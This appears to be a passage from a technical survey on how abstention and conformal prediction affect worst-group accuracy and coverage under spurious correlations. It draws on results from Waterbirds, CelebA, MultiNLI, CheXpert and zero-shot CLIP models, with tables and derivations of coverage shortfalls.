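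### Results on five datasets

Jones and colleagues appear to have made the first systematic comparison of how abstention affects different groups. They trained ordinary ERM networks on five datasets, divided each dataset into groups by label and attribute, and measured accuracy as they raised the confidence threshold.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Worst-group accuracy as the threshold rises |
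|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Rises in places, falls in others |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of Christian identity | Rises in places, falls in others |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung, from a chest X-ray | Support device, such as a chest drain | Rises in places, falls in others |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

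Abstaining on low-confidence examples raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, where abstention helped every group, it helped the worst group least. When the classifier answered half of the examples instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst. In the X-ray data, the worst group tends to be patients who have fluid around the lung but no medical device. These patients matter most clinically because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

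On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was below 50% with no threshold and fell as the threshold rose. So when the network was at least 90% confident about someone in that group, it was right less than half the time, making it more than 40 points overconfident on those answers. Accuracy alone gave a minimum calibration gap of only 8.9 points for a similar network. But the larger figure applies only to the confident answers, and the estimates become noisy at high thresholds, where few answers remain.

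The worst group's accuracy can rise even as the group falls further behind the others. To test for this, Jones and colleagues built a group-agnostic reference, which has as many right and wrong answers as the classifier at each threshold but spreads them over the groups at random. In the example above, with a minimum confidence of 88%, the reference would be about 70% accurate on the minority, compared with 32% for the classifier. The real classifiers did substantially worse than their references on the worst group. Results were similar with confidence measured by how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off.

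### When abstention helps or harms a group

Raising the threshold slightly above $\tau$ removes right answers in proportion to the density $f(\tau)$ and wrong ones in proportion to $f(-\tau)$. Accuracy rises if the wrong answers shrink by a larger fraction than the right ones:

$$\frac{f(-\tau)}{F(-\tau)} \ge \frac{f(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)}$$

Jones and colleagues prove a rule for symmetric margin distributions that are left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of $F$ is concave up to the mean. These include normal distributions, uniform distributions, and equal mixtures of two normal distributions with the same spread. If accuracy is at least 50% with no threshold, it keeps rising as the threshold increases, and if it starts below 50%, it keeps falling. The minority in the example started at 40.1%, so every increase in the threshold made its answers less accurate.

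The rule fits CelebA but not Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was above 50% with no threshold, but the margins were skewed to the left, with a long tail of confident errors. As the threshold increased, worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell. A strict threshold can therefore reduce accuracy even for a group that starts above 50%.

Keeping up with the group-agnostic reference is harder than improving. When the threshold first rises above 50%, it removes borderline answers, about half of which are wrong. If both accuracies are above 50%, the worst group can match the reference at every threshold only if

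$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \le \frac{\text{error rate of the others}}{\text{error rate of the worst group}}$$

With error rates of 5% and 40%, borderline answers would have to be at least eight times as common in the worst group as elsewhere. In simulations with normal distributions, Jones and colleagues found that this rarely happens.

Temperature scaling does not help here, because with two classes it does not change how the answers rank by confidence. It may change how many answers pass a fixed 90% cut-off, but if the classifier answers the same share of inputs before and after scaling, it answers the same inputs and makes the same errors.

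### Abstention after robust training

Because large differences in accuracy make the problem worse, Jones and colleagues repeated the experiments with group DRO. Accuracy was much more similar across groups before any abstention, and worst-group accuracy rose consistently as the threshold rose. It kept up with the group-agnostic reference, except for small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Group DRO also made the groups' margin distributions more alike, although it does not directly aim to.

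A few of the other groups were exceptions. Accuracy on two MultiNLI groups dropped at thresholds so high that the classifier answered less than 1% of their examples. Jones and colleagues read the 20 examples from these groups with the most confident predictions and found that 17 were mislabeled.

Group DRO needs group labels for training, and it does not always make abstention safe. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, error on comments mentioning white people never fell below 14%.

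### The same pattern in models without task training

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested abstention on Waterbirds with three zero-shot models: OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP model trained on LAION data, and SigLIP, a similar model with a different training loss. They tried text descriptions that named only the two classes, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and descriptions that named each of the 200 species. Combining the species scores into two classes was more accurate than using the class names alone. They set thresholds at which the models answered about 90%, 80% or 70% of the validation images.

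| Model | Descriptions | Worst-group error, 90% answered | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | Two classes | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP | Two classes | 73.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP | Two classes | 51.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 200 species | 30.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP | 200 species | 30.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| SigLIP | 200 species | 6.7% | 5.3% | 3.5% |

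Overall error fell in every row as the models answered less often. Worst-group error rose in the three rows where it was above 50% and fell in the other three, as the 50% rule predicts, although SigLIP's rose by only 1.5 points. So the same model's worst-group error can be above or below 50% depending on how the classes are worded.

Sahoo and colleagues also pasted the same birds onto new backgrounds. Switching between land and water changed the difference between the two class scores 1.39 to 1.93 times as much as using a different background of the same type. The threshold therefore partly selects images whose background matches the bird. With species descriptions and a target of 80%, the models also answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often for the least-answered group than they did overall.

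Ranking the images by their highest class score and ignoring the runner-up cut that difference to between 4 and 6 points. But it raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points and did not clearly lower worst-group error. Larger image encoders had no consistent effect on the difference in the share answered, which grew from 13.3 to 31.8 points for OpenAI's CLIP and shrank from 22.0 to 9.1 points for LAION's.

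*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends reporting the performance of such systems separately by sensitive attribute and checking their confidence scores for spurious correlations. It also warns that institutions could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people they would rather not serve.

### From a threshold to a set of labels

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the basic method in three steps. The first is to give each of $n$ held-out examples a score that is high when the model does badly, such as one minus the probability of the true label. The second is to sort the scores and take as the threshold $\hat q$ the one at position

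$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. The third is to give each new example the set of all labels whose score is at most $\hat q$.

For instance, with 99 held-out images and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. A photograph whose two labels have probabilities of 60% and 40% gets both, and one with 80% and 20% gets only the first.

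If new examples come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time, however poor the model's probabilities are. But this guarantee is an average over all examples. If the network gives a photograph of a waterbird over land only a 2% probability of being a waterbird, its set contains only "landbird". The sets can still contain the true label 90% of the time overall because such photographs are rare.

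Angelopoulos and Bates note that the basic score tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. To reduce this, adaptive prediction sets (APS) use a score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one, usually with a random adjustment.

### Worst-group coverage on Waterbirds and CelebA

Octadion and colleagues measured the difference in coverage under a spurious correlation. They trained only a final layer on image features from four pretrained networks, using ERM and four robust methods: last-layer retraining, automatic feature reweighting (which gives more weight to examples the first model gets wrong), balanced subsampling and group DRO. Their ResNet-50 had first been trained on each task, while CLIP, DINOv2 (a self-supervised network) and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 had only been pretrained. They set a coverage target of 90% and resampled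 the held-out and test images so that the two classes were equally common and the attribute matched the label 95% of the time.

The table gives ERM's worst-group coverage for APS with one shared threshold, and the spread, which is the difference between the best and worst training methods.

| Features | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, spread | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 29.0 points | 82.1% | 7.1 points |
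| CLIP | 50.9% | 35.8 points | 82.2% | 5.9 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.7% | 21.7 points | 80.4% | 0.3 points |
| DINOv2 | 81.8% | 4.9 points | 81.3% | 1.3 points |

With CLIP features on Waterbirds, the prediction sets contained the true label for 89% of all images but only 51% of images in the worst group, waterbirds over land. That group's sets held 1.08 labels on average, so most contained a single label, often the wrong one.

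On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group coverage was about 31 percentage points higher with DINOv2 features than with CLIP features. The four networks differ in both architecture and pretraining, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The last two CelebA spreads leave out ERM because its worst-group accuracy there was 26.3% and 20.3%, below a minimum the researchers had set in advance.

Robust training helped considerably where ERM did badly. With CLIP features and one threshold, last-layer retraining raised worst-group coverage on Waterbirds to 85.0%. The gain was smaller when Octadion and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-50 with group DRO, from 56.8% to 73.3%. With the basic score instead of APS, coverage was only 41.0% for the network trained without group DRO and 48.0% for the one trained with it.

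When Octadion and colleagues gave each label-and-attribute group its own threshold, ERM's worst-group coverage rose to between 85.4% and 88.6% in all eight combinations of features and dataset, and the spread across training methods shrank to at most 2.4 points. On Waterbirds, the average prediction set grew, for example from 0.98 to 1.21 labels with CLIP features and ERM.

### How group size and scores determine the shortfall

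The size of the shortfall follows from two things: how common the worst group is in the held-out data, and how its scores differ from everyone else's. Let $\pi$ be the worst group's share of those data. Let $F_w$ and $F_o$ give the fraction of true labels with a score of at most a given value, in the worst group and in all other groups together. Ignoring ties and sampling error, the shared threshold $\hat q$ satisfies

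$$\pi F_w(\hat q) + (1-\pi)F_o(\hat q) = 1-\alpha$$

The left side equals $F_w(\hat q) + (1-\pi)[F_o(\hat q) - F_w(\hat q)]$, and $F_w(\hat q)$ is the worst group's coverage. Moving it to the other side gives its shortfall from the target:

$$(1-\alpha) - F_w(\hat q) = (1-\pi)\,[F_o(\hat q) - F_w(\hat q)]$$

For ERM with CLIP features on Waterbirds, coverage in the worst group is 50.9%, which is 39.1 points below the 90% target. The group's share of the data, $\pi$, is 2.5%, so the difference in coverage between it and the other groups must be 39.1 / 0.975, or 40.1 points. The other groups therefore need coverage of only 91.0%, one point above the target, to bring the average to 90%. Group errors cancel in the same way in the overall signed calibration gap.

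The shortfall is at most $1-\pi$ times the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between $F_o$ and $F_w$, which is the largest difference between them at any score. Octadion and colleagues found that the shortfalls were 59% to 93% of this maximum on Waterbirds and 43% to 58% on CelebA. Robust training can reduce the shortfall by making the two score distributions more alike.

The CelebA figures need to be read separately because the evaluation data reverse the usual correlation. Octadion and colleagues coded both "blond" and "male" as 1 and made the two codes match 95% of the time, so blond men became 47.5% of the held-out data instead of about 1%. Those 7,095 examples were repeated draws from only about 140 photographs.

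With ResNet-50 features, blond men were still the worst-covered group, even though there were enough of them to strongly influence the shared threshold. By the identity, their shortfall of 7.9 points corresponds to a 15.0-point difference in coverage between them and the other groups, which were covered about 97% of the time. If blond men were as rare as in the original data, they would have little influence on the threshold, and their coverage would probably be lower. The CelebA results therefore don't show that sets from a shared threshold are nearly reliable for blond men in ordinary use.

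Changing only the test mix shifts the overall average coverage but leaves each group's coverage the same, because the threshold is already fixed. Averaged over the training methods, CLIP features on Waterbirds gave about 89% coverage when the background matched the bird 95% of the time. If all four groups were equally common, the same sets would cover about 85%.

### What coverage says about calibration error

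Octadion and colleagues use "calibration" to mean choosing the conformal threshold, and did not measure ECE. Their results cannot be converted into ECE, because a model's coverage and ECE can each change while the other stays the same.

Temperature scaling is an example of the first case. With two classes and the basic score, it changes the scores but not their order. The same held-out example therefore sets the conformal threshold, and the prediction sets don't change. Each group's coverage stays the same even if overall ECE falls from 4% to zero.

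This is only approximately true with more classes. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, tested six networks on image datasets with 10 to 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling left overall coverage within 0.1 points of the target and hardly changed the size of the basic sets. It did affect the APS sets. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, their average size grew from 5.31 to 9.14 labels, while the coverage error on the worst-covered 5% of classes fell from 12.6 to 9.0 points. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) also found that standard recalibration makes adaptive sets larger.

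By contrast, using a separate threshold for each group raised worst-group coverage by up to 34.5 points. This left the model's probabilities unchanged, so its ECE did not change either.

A calibrated model can still have poor coverage of a label-and-attribute group. In the earlier example of 2,000 birds over land, an ideal predictor was 90% confident about every image and had an ECE of zero. With a coverage target of 85%, its conformal sets would contain only the more likely label, so they would cover 90% of all the images but only 32% of the waterbirds.

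Coverage can still help show whether errors are confident when accuracy is also known. With ResNet-50 features on Waterbirds, ERM classified 51.0% of the worst group correctly, and its prediction sets included the true label for 56.4% of the group. The sets therefore probably left out the true label for most of the birds it misclassified. On CelebA, the corresponding figures were 41.6% and 82.1%, so at least 40% of the worst group's sets must have contained both labels and given no information about hair colour.
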